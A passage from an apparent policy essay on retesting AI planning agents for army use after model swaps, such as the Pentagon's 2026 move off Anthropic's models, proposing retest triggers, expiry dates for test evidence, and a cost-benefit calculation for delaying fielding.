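The Pentagon has just made a very large model change. In March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use, and gave the Pentagon and its contractors six months to stop using the company's products. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports contractors' estimates that recertification could take from months to a year and a half. Palantir's Maven system alone contained many prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that by September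 the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work to other models.

Security approval allows a model to run on a secret network, but it doesn't show that prompts written for one model work as well with another, or that officers will catch the new model's mistakes. The Department of War wants systems with parts that vendors can replace quickly, and DVIDS describes COA-GPT's components as easy to swap. Easily swapped parts make installation quicker, but the old test results don't automatically apply to the new combination. Richard and colleagues cite work in which the software framework connecting several agents affected performance about as much as the choice of model did.

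For the brigade's agent, the army could agree on the retests in advance:

| What has changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New maps or reference documents | The component trial, which software can run overnight |
| A new tool or subagent | The component and integration trials |
| A new model | Both of these, a small staff trial and the red team's successful attacks |
| A new role, such as planning artillery fire | All five stages |
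| The agent no longer matches its frozen copy | A search for the cause, then the staff trial if plans have changed in ways that matter |
| The enemy finds a new way to deceive it | The red team's work and the wargame |

This table is a judgment, but a cautious one, because after each change the agent repeats the stages whose results that change is most likely to affect. If a new model fails, operators can restore the previous one. They should also restore its old memory, since an old model with new memories is another untested combination.

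Evidence also goes out of date without any announced change, as officers leave, habits form and the enemy learns. For the kinds of AI its manual covers, the Department of Defense already requires a monitoring plan and criteria for testing after fielding. Richard and colleagues also want conditions under which evidence expires and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. They don't say how long evidence should last, and they list how much change should trigger a retest as an open problem.

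The first expiry dates will therefore be educated guesses. For the planning agent, component and red-team results could stay valid for six months, staff trials for a year and the field exercise for two years, unless one of the listed changes makes them out of date sooner. The army can lengthen a period if two retests in a row give nearly the same result, and should shorten it if a result has changed a lot.

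When the test evidence for an agent expires, the agent should automatically be limited to fewer tasks. Staffs might still use it to summarize reports, but not to draft plans. Without such a penalty, busy officials would let the expiry dates pass without renewing the evidence. In combat, a commander could extend the agent's full use for 30 days by signing an explanation.

### Cost, secrecy and speed

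The staff trial mainly takes people's time. If 24 staffs of 15 officers each spend four days on it, it takes 1,440 working days. Much of this needn't be extra, because staffs already practice planning in exercises, and organizers can randomly choose when the staffs use the agent. The amount of testing should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do, so an agent that formats leave requests needs little more than a component trial.

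Secrecy creates two problems. First, if the agent runs on its vendor's computers, the vendor may see the test problems, so testers should run it on government machines. Second, under the Pentagon's manual, testers should seek access to training data and model parameters, but a commercial AI company may refuse to provide them. Testers can still learn a lot from the agent's behavior, but without that access they will have less reason to expect the same behavior in new situations, so the army should set earlier expiry dates.

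Short update cycles are less of an obstacle to testing than they seem. Even if vendors meet the Pentagon's 30-day target, a brigade doesn't have to install every new model. It can keep using the approved model while testers examine the new one, and it lacks only the new model's improvements in the meantime. The component trial, the integration trial and a small staff trial might fit into a month if the test problems are ready and a few staffs are on call. The brigade can install urgent security repairs before the retests.

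The most serious objection is that delay also leads to deaths. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, argued in October that the Army can't hold back out of fear, because its enemies will use AI whatever rules the Army adopts. He is right that waiting does harm, and a rough calculation helps to show when the benefits of waiting outweigh that harm.

Suppose that in a war, a sound planning agent would save two lives a month, and testing it would take one month. An agent with a serious hidden flaw would cause ten deaths a month until somebody noticed. If that took six months, the flaw would cause 60 deaths, while skipping the test would save at most two lives. The test is then worth the delay if the chance of such a flaw is above about 3 percent, or about 6 percent if the test would catch only half of these flaws. But if users would notice the flaw within three days, it would cause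 only one death, and the army should field the agent immediately unless the chance of a flaw is above two in three.

All these numbers are invented, and in a real case testers would have to estimate the chance of a flaw partly by judgment. The time it takes to notice a flaw matters most, and testers can estimate it by planting errors in the staff trial. In peacetime, a month's delay causes no battle deaths. During a war, the army can start by giving the agent jobs where mistakes show up quickly, such as scheduling truck convoys, and test it further before trusting it with an attack.
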